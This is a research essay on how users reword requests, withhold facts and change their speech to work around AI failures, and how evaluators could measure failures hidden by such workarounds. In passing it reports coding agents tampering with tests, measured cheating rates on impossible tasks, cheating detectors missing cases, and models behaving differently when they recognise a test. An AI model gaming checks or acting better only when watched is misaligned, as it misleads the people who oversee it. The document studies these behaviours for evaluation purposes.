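Allu and Kagan blame this partly on "prompting fatigue". Writing requests and waiting for answers took effort that people could have spent comparing events, so they often chose one near the top of the list. The chatbot users also couldn't see what kinds of event were available, and they asked for things the catalogue didn't contain or searched too narrowly.

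The extra time came from having to write requests at all, and part of it was spent waiting. Someone who types "something fun on Friday" isn't working around a failure. But adding defensive clauses would presumably take attention too, leaving less for checking the answer. The effect also depends on the task, because people looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with the chatbot as with the menus.

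The time people spend rewording is a poor measure of how much it bothers them. *Promptile* (2026) tested a tool that gives users pieces of prompting material to select, edit and combine. People took longer on average to write prompts with the tool, though this difference may be due to chance, and they reported less frustration. Without it, they often had to fix a prompt after a poor answer, which one participant compared to "a long conversation without a clear result". The researchers conclude that the type of effort matters more than the total time.

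People who write prompts for image generators have similar complaints. Participants in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) struggled most with finding keywords that suited the model, which led to a lot of trial and error. One "had to try many variants" and found that long prompts made the pictures worse. But participants generally described the mental load as acceptable, and a tool that asked them visual questions instead didn't significantly change how they rated their workload.

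Some evidence suggests that writing more prompts isn't tiring in itself. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) examined 16 people who each wrote between 3 and 26 prompts while designing a building. Neither the number of prompts nor the number of words was significantly related to changes in their mental load. But with only 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

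In the same study, people who wrote more prompts that built on an earlier answer had larger drops in mental load (r = −0.57). The result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but it is plausible, because building on an answer can be a way to develop an idea, as when an architect asks for a variation on a design. The student who kept asking for a recipe they had the ingredients for, by contrast, was only trying to get what they had originally requested.

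### Facts that people leave out

Leaving a detail out of a request takes no extra typing, but it may make the answer worse. One Reddit tip is to ask about bananas in general instead of mentioning that one made you feel unwell. Suppose 100 people feel unwell after eating a banana, and 10 of them are allergic. If they all mention the symptom and the chatbot always suggests an allergy, the 90 who aren't allergic worry needlessly. If they all ask about bananas in general and learn that bananas are safe for most people, the 10 who are allergic get false reassurance.

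IBM's *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?* (2026) describes a more familiar case, in which a customer can't get a refund from a customer service bot. The customer drops "the niceties and the backstory" and repeats the request in short, clear sentences until the bot grants it. The example is a staff writer's illustration, not data. Dropping the backstory does no harm if the refund depends only on an order number, but it may remove the customer's whole case if they are asking for an exception to the rules because of an illness.

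Nobody has measured how often people withhold facts because they expect a bad response. Similar scores for detail in Zhang and Yu's study suggest that customers don't leave much out of their opening messages on average, but the customer in IBM's example cuts the story only after the bot has failed. Patients in the Oxford medical trial mostly seem to have left out symptoms because they didn't know what mattered, not because they expected a bad answer, but the omission looks the same in a log either way.

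### Habits that stop working

It takes time to discover a workaround, and the company may replace the model before that time has paid off. Let f be the failure rate with natural wording and g the rate with the workaround, as before. If a failure costs the user c minutes, the extra wording takes w minutes per request, and finding the workaround took L minutes, then the user saves time overall only if

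n × [(f − g) × c − w] > L

where n is the number of requests the user makes before the model changes.

Suppose the clause lowers the failure rate from 30% to 10%, as in the earlier invented example. If a failure wastes 10 minutes and the clause takes 6 seconds (0.1 minutes) to type, adding it saves an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9 minutes per request. A user who spent an hour finding the clause recovers that time after 32 requests. A developer who makes ten such requests a day recovers it on the fourth day. Someone who makes one a week needs more than seven months, and may well be using a different model by then. Occasional users therefore have the least to gain from learning workarounds, even if they run into the same failures.

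Keeping a workaround that a new model no longer needs often wastes only the 6 seconds it takes to type. But some workarounds make the new model worse, as old instructions to double-check do with Claude Opus 5. The user may not realize the workaround is the cause, because it used to help. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) also points out that some advanced models appear to benefit less from complex prompts, so elaborate techniques may lose their value even when they do no harm.

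The users Zhu and colleagues studied varied their phrasing more after switching to GPT-4, so people don't necessarily keep their old habits. This finding doesn't show how much time they lost finding new wording, or whether they dropped the right habits.

### Changing how one speaks

Some people need workarounds much more often than others. Speech recognition, which turns speech into text for voice assistants and dictation, is the best-studied example. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans. They found that the word error rate was up to twice as high for African American speakers, according to *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021). Because these were recordings, the speakers couldn't notice an error and try again more carefully.

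A user who faces twice the error rate may have to repeat commands more often. Suppose a system mishears 10% of one person's words and 20% of another's, and each error is independent. It would hear every word of a five-word command correctly 59% of the time for the first person (0.9⁵) and 33% of the time for the second (0.8⁵). If both repeat the command until every word is right, the first needs 1.7 attempts on average and the second needs about 3. Real systems can often act on a command despite a wrong word, so users probably repeat themselves less than this.

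Mengesha and colleagues studied the work of rewording before today's chatbots existed. They had 30 African American users of voice technology record their experiences over two weeks, in videos and written answers. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to be understood. One got better results by talking "real clear" and avoiding slang. When asked how these changes made them feel, 20 said bothered, 16 frustrated and 5 self-conscious. One young woman objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am".

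The researchers chose only people who had experienced errors and believed that their way of speaking caused them, so the 93% isn't an estimate for African Americans in general. The study had no comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, such as dialling the wrong contact, may be just as common for everyone. Of the 28 participants who changed their speech, 15 agreed that they had to because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, and 9 disagreed.

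"Changing how one speaks" could also mean several things. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people tend to lengthen their vowels after an error, which isn't a matter of dialect. Giving up a feature of one's dialect is a larger change. African American Vernacular English has its own systematic grammar, including a "be" for habitual actions. "She be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, cite research showing that speech recognition often fails on this construction. A speaker who avoids it has to find another way to say that an action is habitual, or leave that meaning out.

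#### Code-switching for a smart speaker

Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas who asked a Google Home, a smart speaker, about health. Participants consistently felt that they had to code-switch to use it. Code-switching means changing one's language or way of speaking, and sometimes appearance and behaviour, to suit a setting. Black Americans often do it in places where they have met prejudice or exclusion. According to earlier work that Harrington and colleagues quote, it can bring "coping fatigue, confusion, missteps and distraction".

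To use a device meant for the home, these participants had to speak in a way that many Black Americans associate with guarding against other people's prejudice. Counting extra seconds or repeated commands doesn't capture that burden. The study was exploratory and can't show how much of the burden came from dialect and how much from unfamiliarity with the device. Harrington and colleagues cite other research in which older adults had trouble with basics such as the wake word, the phrase that makes the device start listening.

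Liang and Wassink show that the problem persisted into the mid-2020s. Between July 2023 and August 2025, they surveyed 215 people, mostly young adults, in four places in the United States. The participants were mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. Most said that voice technology failed to consider their cultural background and needed constant adjustment. They described switching dialect, exaggerating their pronunciation and controlling their frustration.

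Many of them understood that the designers hadn't considered people like them, but still took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. Self-blame was less common in the earlier diary study, where 5 of the 30 participants attributed errors to how they had spoken and most blamed the technology. Liang and Wassink also cite evidence that switching between dialects can take mental effort, because the speaker has to suppress one of them. Their survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it doesn't show how much more these participants adjusted than other people did.

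Such adjustments can also hide the inequality from evaluators. Imagine that a voice assistant fails on 10% of requests from speakers of standard English, who talk as they normally do. It would fail on 30% of requests from speakers of another dialect if they did the same, but they bring that down to 10% by changing how they speak. Error rates in everyday use would then be the same for both groups, although only one had to adjust. Tests on recordings of people's ordinary speech, like the ones in 2020, avoid this problem.

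#### Second languages and typed requests

People who speak English as a second language also change how they talk to voice assistants, but not always because the assistant fails. Harrington and colleagues cite studies in which these users "perform" Standard English to practise it or to present themselves as upwardly mobile. The effort is part of what learners want when they choose the assistant as a practice partner, but they don't have that choice if it doesn't support their first language.

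We know much less about typed requests to language models. Typed text has no accent to mishear, and a model that can translate a pasted essay when told only "to English" can probably handle a good deal of nonstandard grammar. But it may understand a request and still answer it less well than one in standard English. Some people may write in standard English, or in English instead of their first language, because they expect better answers. If so, they may express themselves less exactly and have more trouble noticing mistakes in the reply. This is a guess based on what happens with speech, and checking it would require comparing the same people's requests in both dialects or languages.

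### Lost trust and abandoned tasks

Even when rewording works, users who no longer trust a system have to check what it does. One of Mengesha and colleagues' participants had an awkward conversation after Siri called the wrong person, and wanted it to say aloud whom it was calling. Of the 22 participants who explained why they were dissatisfied, 7 mentioned having to do the task themselves and 4 mentioned proofreading or editing. A woman who reread every word of a message she had dictated and corrected it said she "might as well have typed it out" herself. Tang and colleagues classed nine in ten coding-agent failures as losing users only effort or trust, but that loss can be serious when people use a tool to save effort.

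Some people stop using voice assistants. Liang and Wassink cite a finding by Pospisil and colleagues that about 76% of people who consider the effort and concerns involved in voice assistants excessive never return to them. Because the figure covers only those people, it doesn't show what share of all users give up. It also doesn't separate rewording from the other effort and concerns.

Studies of how users adjust can miss people who give up. Liang and Wassink surveyed regular users of voice technology, and Mengesha and colleagues required participants to use it at least a few times a month. Suppose 100 people try an assistant, 40 give up because it mishears them, and the other 60 learn to speak to it differently. A survey of current users can reach only the 60 who still find the effort worthwhile. Average satisfaction among current users may even rise as the least satisfied leave.

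Despite these problems, Liang and Wassink's participants expected the technology to work well, and most were willing to help improve it. Some participants in the diary study offered to share voice samples. People who join such studies are probably more willing to help than most users, but their answers suggest that users may stay silent about failures because nobody has asked them.

### Could machine-friendly speech spread?

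More speculatively, talking to machines might change how people talk and think elsewhere. In a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues call this "robotoid humanness". They argue that when people repeatedly deal with an AI system that seems social, they gradually make themselves easier for it to process. In Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), Inci Toral-Manson, one of the researchers, says the risk is that "we slowly adjust ourselves to fit what AI can handle".

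The proposed mechanism is a loop in which the system responds to what someone says, and responses that keep the exchange running smoothly reward the person for being clear and predictable. The person tends to mirror the system as it adapts to them. Ozturkcan and colleagues combine this with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts the world and itself and revises those predictions. On this account, people's sense of self depends partly on how others respond to them. The researchers think algorithmic feedback mostly confirms that existing sense of self, whereas other people disagree and surprise us.

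They expect the process to speed up when algorithms anticipate what people want and so narrow their choices, when people let AI write their emails and dating profiles, or when a chatbot offers affirmation that feels like a relationship. Toral-Manson thinks someone who asks a chatbot about train times 20 times a day is much less exposed than someone who tells one about their day every night. By that reasoning, a developer who keeps typing "do not change the tests" isn't the person most at risk.

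The paper contains no measurements, and Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, describes it as entirely theoretical. This is easy to miss in the University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, which says the research "has found" that such interactions can reshape or destabilise people's self-perception. The researchers suggest testing the theory by following people through repeated conversations with AI and measuring whether they unconsciously become clearer, more consistent and more predictable. If the theory is right, the effect should be strongest with the most humanlike systems.

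Some existing results bear on these predictions, though none tests them properly. Zhu and colleagues found that regular users quickly settle on a few phrasings. This looks like growing consistency, but people also form habits with many non-social tools. Derner and colleagues found no sign that people took on a chatbot's overall style, but they tested this over only eight minutes. In the ChatGPT requests that Šekrst and Karlić studied, people left more unsaid in 2025 than in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with people making themselves ever clearer for the machine.

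Toral-Manson's early signs of the effect are also mixed. People change how they speak to voice assistants, and applicants write CVs for screening software, but both could be deliberate tactics for a particular audience. Toral-Manson also mentions writers who avoid certain words and punctuation so that readers won't mistake them for a chatbot, which moves their style away from the machine's.

Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) similarly suggest in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with language models spread into their exchanges with each other. Code-switching is a reason to doubt that this happens automatically, since many people speak one way at work and another at home for decades without losing either. People may be less able to keep habits separate if they never notice forming them, which is the situation Ozturkcan and colleagues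 have in mind. Only long-term measurements of how people talk to each other could settle whether the habits spread.

### When adapting is a useful skill

Some adjustments are harmless. People adapt to each other all the time, sometimes with pleasure. *Est-ce que vous compute?* (2021), a philosophical paper on code-switching and AI, points out that people also code-switch to show that they belong to a group. Students in Ostrand and colleagues' study often used a simulated agent's word for a sofa even when it would have understood their own, which probably did them no harm. Most tools take some learning, and a person who learns one well can do things that a beginner can't.

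Writing a clearer request can also improve the user's thinking. A user who has to say who will read a report may realise they haven't decided. *Less Back-and-Forth* cites evidence that well-structured prompts can reduce the number of revisions. It also notes that many users don't know what details to include, so teaching them could save time even if the model never made a mistake.

But extra effort doesn't always help the user. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots with deliberate obstacles, some of which repeatedly took the answer out of view. All of them made the work more demanding and frustrating than using ordinary ChatGPT. Some participants put the extra effort into their writing. Others put it into dealing with the obstacle, and one became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing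 ideas. A user who has to keep repairing a prompt can lose their train of thought in much the same way, although the obstacles in the study weren't prompt-writing tasks.

One way to tell skill from repair work is to ask whether the wording would also help with a person. Another is to ask whether it would still be worth using if the system's maker fixed the fault. The answers to these two questions sometimes differ.

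| What the user does | Would it help with a person? | Would it still be useful after a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Says who will read the report | Yes | Yes |
| Adds "do not change the tests" for an agent that tampers with them | Rarely | No |
| Asks for an opinion without revealing a preference | Often | Much less |
| Switches from dialect to standard English | With some people | No |

The last row shows why the second question is better. A listener who knew a Black user's dialect wouldn't need the user to switch to Standard English, and neither would a speech recogniser that handled the dialect properly. A user who switches for a smart speaker is therefore making up for a fault in the system. The first test would count the switch as practising a valuable skill, because Standard English helps in many job interviews. But Harrington and colleagues cite the scholar April Baker-Bell, who argues that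 the demand for such switching itself needs questioning.

Learning to ask a neutral question, one that doesn't reveal a preference, is useful in general because friends also tend to agree with what we seem to want. It becomes repair work when the user has to hide something a good adviser would need, as with the banana. A single prompt can involve both the general skill and the repair work, and a user may learn a real skill because of a fault the maker should have fixed.

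Users spend time rewording requests, and their employers may pay for that time, but the company that could fix the fault does neither. If a million people each spend 6 seconds a day on a clause that a fix would make unnecessary, together they spend nearly 1,700 hours a day. A fix that took engineers 5,000 hours would save users that much time in about three days. But 6 seconds is too little for most people to complain about, so the company may never learn that the fix is worth making.

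## How can evaluators find failures that users have learned to avoid?

Evaluators can take prompts that people have written, delete the clauses users added to prevent failures, and run both versions on the same model. If the model fails more often without those clauses, the difference in failure rates gives an estimate of how many failures those clauses were preventing. No published study appears to have done this with ordinary users' prompts, but several experiments have done something similar.

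### Deleting the defensive clauses

This removal test has five steps:

1. Collect a random sample of real prompts, along with any files or earlier messages the model saw.
2. Mark the defensive clauses, such as "do not change the tests".
3. Copy each prompt without those clauses and leave everything else alone.
4. Run both versions on the same model with the same settings, preferably several times, because answers vary.
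5. Judge all the results by the same standard and compare the failure rates.

Suppose 1,000 prompts contain a defensive clause, and the model fails on 80 of them (8%) as written and on 200 (20%) without the clauses. Then the failure rate in the log is 12 percentage points lower than it would be without the clauses. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 15 points. With only 100 prompts, it would run from about 2 to 22, which is too wide to be much use.

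The 12-point increase applies only to prompts that contain a clause. If 60% of all prompts contain one, the overall failure rate would be 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points higher without the clauses.

Whoever judges the results shouldn't see the prompts. A judge who has just read "do not change the tests" may notice an edited test that they would otherwise overlook. The definition of failure should also exclude legitimate edits. In Dhuri's experiment with and without a rules file, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests. Dhuri therefore looked for narrower signs of tampering, such as checks that had disappeared from existing tests. As another safeguard, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) restores the original tests in its impossible coding tasks before judging the agent's code.

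Automatic judges will miss some failures. Two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used to detect cheating caught 86–89% of it on short coding tasks but only 42–65% on larger ones. If a judge missed half the failures in both versions of the prompts, the measured rates in the invented example would be 4% and 10%, and the hidden gap would appear to be 6 percentage points instead of 12.

Deleting any words can change a model's answers, so evaluators also need a control. They could delete a harmless phrase of similar length from a third copy of each prompt. If that raises the failure rate by 2 points, they shouldn't attribute the full 12-point increase to removing the defensive clauses.

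### Clauses that state real requirements

The test's main flaw is that some clauses that look defensive state real requirements. If another team is rewriting the payments folder, for example, an agent that hasn't been warned does nothing wrong by editing it.

Human reviewers could sort the clauses by asking whether a competent colleague with the same files would need each instruction. Two reviewers who know that kind of work could do this separately, before seeing any results, and mark doubtful clauses as unclear. Asking users why they included the clauses would also help, though some will have forgotten or copied the wording from someone else.

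Suppose that of the 120 extra failures in the example, 70 involve clauses a colleague wouldn't need, 30 involve real requirements and 20 are unclear. The hidden failure rate is then between 7 and 9 points, instead of 12.

The test also can't restore what users left out. If someone asks about bananas in general to avoid mentioning a symptom, there is nothing to delete. Users may also have changed the rest of the request, such as by giving the agent a smaller job than they used to. The test will therefore probably find only some of the failures that users avoid.

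### Experiments that come close

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a removal test. It examines prompts that software developers write for products built on language models. The researchers listed 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt included ten of the 20, in different combinations, so the researchers could compare how well a model met each requirement when the prompt included it and when it didn't.

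Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average across three models, all now old. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share rose to 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' existing prompts. Evaluators who run a removal test might similarly find that many clauses don't prevent any failures.

A prompt clause that isn't useful now may become useful after a model update. Between versions of the same model, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, for example, made it 14% less likely to mention customer support unless the prompt asked for it. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the removal test whenever the model changed.

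Yang and colleagues also found that the more requirements a prompt stated, the less reliably models followed each one. Deleting five clauses at once could therefore help the model follow the rest of the prompt, hiding some of the harm from the deletion. Evaluators could check this by also deleting clauses one at a time. Many of the study's requirements were ordinary specifications, such as a warning about the weather, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how much defensive clauses reduce failures.

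Other researchers start with a bare prompt and add protective wording. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. The rewriting never happened when the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the existing code. If every user had already added that sentence, their logs would contain no sign of the problem.

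Anthropic made a similar comparison on tasks that a model can't complete honestly. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each of two models cheated, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model and task | No instruction against cheating | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
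| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating on coding tasks by 17.5 percentage points, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it when operating a computer, though that increase may be due to chance. Still, the results give no reason to assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another. As with other tests that use impossible tasks, the percentages don't apply to everyday work.

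Companies also test their own protective wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company can easily compare results with and without such instructions because it wrote them and knows their purpose. To test the protective clauses that users write, the company would first have to find them.

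### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI already has most of the tools for a removal test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour's rate would rise or fall 84% of the time when the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its predictions of the rates themselves were rougher, and one was 21 times too low.

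These replays keep any workaround clauses the users wrote, so they predict how often the new model will fail with those clauses in place. Replaying old prompts on a new image model has the same limitation. OpenAI could turn the method into a removal test just by adding a second set of replays with the clauses deleted.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model may behave unusually well when a conversation looks like a test, and the removal test would then find too few failures.

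Researchers outside the company can't use its private logs, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat was a usable substitute. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat's age matters more for a removal test, because its prompts may contain outdated workarounds and will lack newer ones.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and online services, and deleting a clause from a request may make them do more damage. Using coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues gave the agent a copy of the code and had another model imitate its tools' responses. When a third model compared a real session with its simulated version, it identified the real one only about half the time, no better than guessing.

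### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Williams and colleagues regenerate only one answer, which they acknowledge may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other. Sending the user's later messages unchanged doesn't solve this. If the recorded user wrote "you committed that too early" but the new agent hasn't committed anything, the message makes no sense.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead uses a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The system first reads a recorded coding session and builds a model of the user's intents. Each intent includes something the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying it and, often, the conditions under which the user would ask for it.

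In one session, a developer wanted a command to print its help text in certain cases. When a code review suggested adding a hint to explain why the help text appeared, the developer asked for that too, provided it was a small change. The intent model includes the hint only if a review suggests it. The simulated user asked for the hint in a replay where the new agent's review suggested it, but not in one where the review didn't mention it.

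After each agent turn, the simulator judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met, updates its list of intents and writes the next message. It imitates the user's style using a profile of features such as message length, punctuation and words like "please". The profile doesn't cover prohibitions or warnings.

#### Testing the simulator

Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 real sessions. For each session, they told one agent to repeat the actions the user had objected to and another to avoid them. If the simulator behaves like the real user, the second agent should do better. The second agent's win rate was 66.3%, counting ties as half a win, where 50% would mean the simulator favored neither agent. With the three other simulators, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could easily be chance.

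The winner of each comparison was the agent with the higher burden-adjusted success, which takes account of how many messages the user had to send:

burden-adjusted success = success × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

Success is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, and both message counts leave out the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals, the real user sent 4 messages and the simulated user needed 9. Adding one to each count gives a score of 80% × 5/10 = 40%. If the simulated user had needed only one message for the same success, the score would be 80% × 5/2 = 200%. Scores can exceed 100%, so they aren't true percentages.

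Counting messages is a sensible way to penalise agents that need constant correction, but it doesn't measure the care that went into each message. A developer might spend ten minutes writing an opening request full of prohibitions and then need no further messages. The score would show no burden, even though the developer did the work of correcting the agent in advance.

The choice of sessions also excludes developers whose clauses prevented every problem and those who repaired the code by hand without complaining. Kim and colleagues used only sessions in which the user had objected at least once, because they needed a problem for their agents to repeat or avoid. They also assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to.

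The system could still help with a removal test. An evaluator could delete "do not change the tests" from the opening request but keep it as a criterion in the intent model. If the agent then changed a test, the simulated user should object, and the replay would show the objection. Kim and colleagues didn't try this. They always sent the opening request as the user wrote it.

#### How the opening request affects rankings

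They did find signs that the best agent depends on how much users specify at the start. They replayed 58 of the sessions with five models and compared sessions that began with detailed requests to those that began with brief ones. After detailed requests, GPT-6 Sol scored highest, with 78.1 to Claude Opus 5.5's 70.5. After brief requests, Opus scored highest, with 90.7 to GPT-6 Sol's 76.4. The two groups contained different tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so the wording may not be the cause. Replaying the detailed sessions with shortened requests would help show whether it is.

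In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents supplied their own sessions. They predicted how three named agents would rank, read replays of up to three turns without knowing which agent was which, and then ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, including 10 who changed their first choice. Twelve said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

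Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 of the 16 people would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. The participants' predictions were therefore not much better than guesses. This suggests that people know less than they think about which agent suits them, though judgements based on three turns may also be unreliable.

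### Do simulated users write like real ones?

Participants in that study said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them and another 38% partly did. Most user simulators aren't based on a recording of a particular person, and several studies from 2026 found that simulated users are easier to deal with than real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The customer service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once and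 to politely try another approach when something went wrong, where a person might complain.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found much the same when they compared seven simulators with 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also gave much more positive feedback. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was closer to real users on most measures, but it was trained on data from WildChat, which was also the source of some of the test conversations.

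Results also depend on whom the simulator is meant to represent. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries carried out simulated shopping tasks. Among the American participants, agents succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers. A test with simulated users could therefore miss failures that mostly affect people who already have to change how they speak to machines.

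None of these three studies measured whether simulators write defensive clauses. Most simulators start each conversation with no record of the tested agent's past failures, so they have little basis for writing such clauses. A simulator trained on old logs might copy some, but those would guard against the failures of older models.

A simulator that doesn't know the workarounds can still be a poor stand-in for a new user. New users are often vague and leave out facts the system needs, while most simulators explain too much. Success rates measured with these simulators may therefore be too high for new users, and may also be a poor guide to how well the system works for experienced ones.

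Researchers could measure how often real users add defensive clauses and tell the simulator to add them as often. *DiverseDialogue* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for traits such as age, mood and formality, and reduced the average difference between simulated and human conversations by 54%. But when Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, even though some of its habits became more human.

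### New users, long-term users and abandoned requests

Evaluators could recruit panels of new users instead of guessing what people would write without their workarounds. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people attempt the same tasks with the same agent, and evaluators could do the same with a group of newcomers and a group of regular users. They would need about 130 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 8%.

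Not all of the difference would come from workarounds, because regular users may also explain their tasks better. Reviewers could separate the two by rerunning the regular users' prompts without the defensive clauses. Truly new users are also increasingly hard to find, since someone new to one chatbot may have learned habits from another. Anyone running such a panel should ask participants how familiar they are with AI and how often they use it, as Seshadri and colleagues did.

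Evaluators could follow the same users over time to see what happened just before someone first added a clause to a request. If the clause usually appears soon after a related failure, it is probably a workaround. If it appears in a user's first request, the user may have copied it from someone else or be stating a real requirement. Evaluators could also count how many naturally worded requests each user makes before the first failure, which is a better guide to the true failure rate than the number of complaints.

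Such a study would have to continue through at least one change of model to find out whether people drop clauses they no longer need. Researchers would also need consent to keep each person's conversations together for months. People who know that researchers are reading their conversations may write differently. Those who give up on the system would leave the study early, so researchers would need to contact them and ask why they gave up.

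Logs and replays can't reveal requests that people no longer make. Someone whose agent once damaged a database may still use the agent every day but never give it access to a database again. To find such cases, evaluators have to ask people what they used to request and why they stopped. Asking about a specific task, such as the last one they decided to do themselves, would probably work better than asking generally whether they avoid anything.

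People will forget some of the requests they stopped making, and they will have dropped others without consciously deciding to. Some people will have stopped for reasons unrelated to failure, such as cost or a new job. Evaluators could test the remaining requests on current models, because some of the failures may have disappeared since people last tried.
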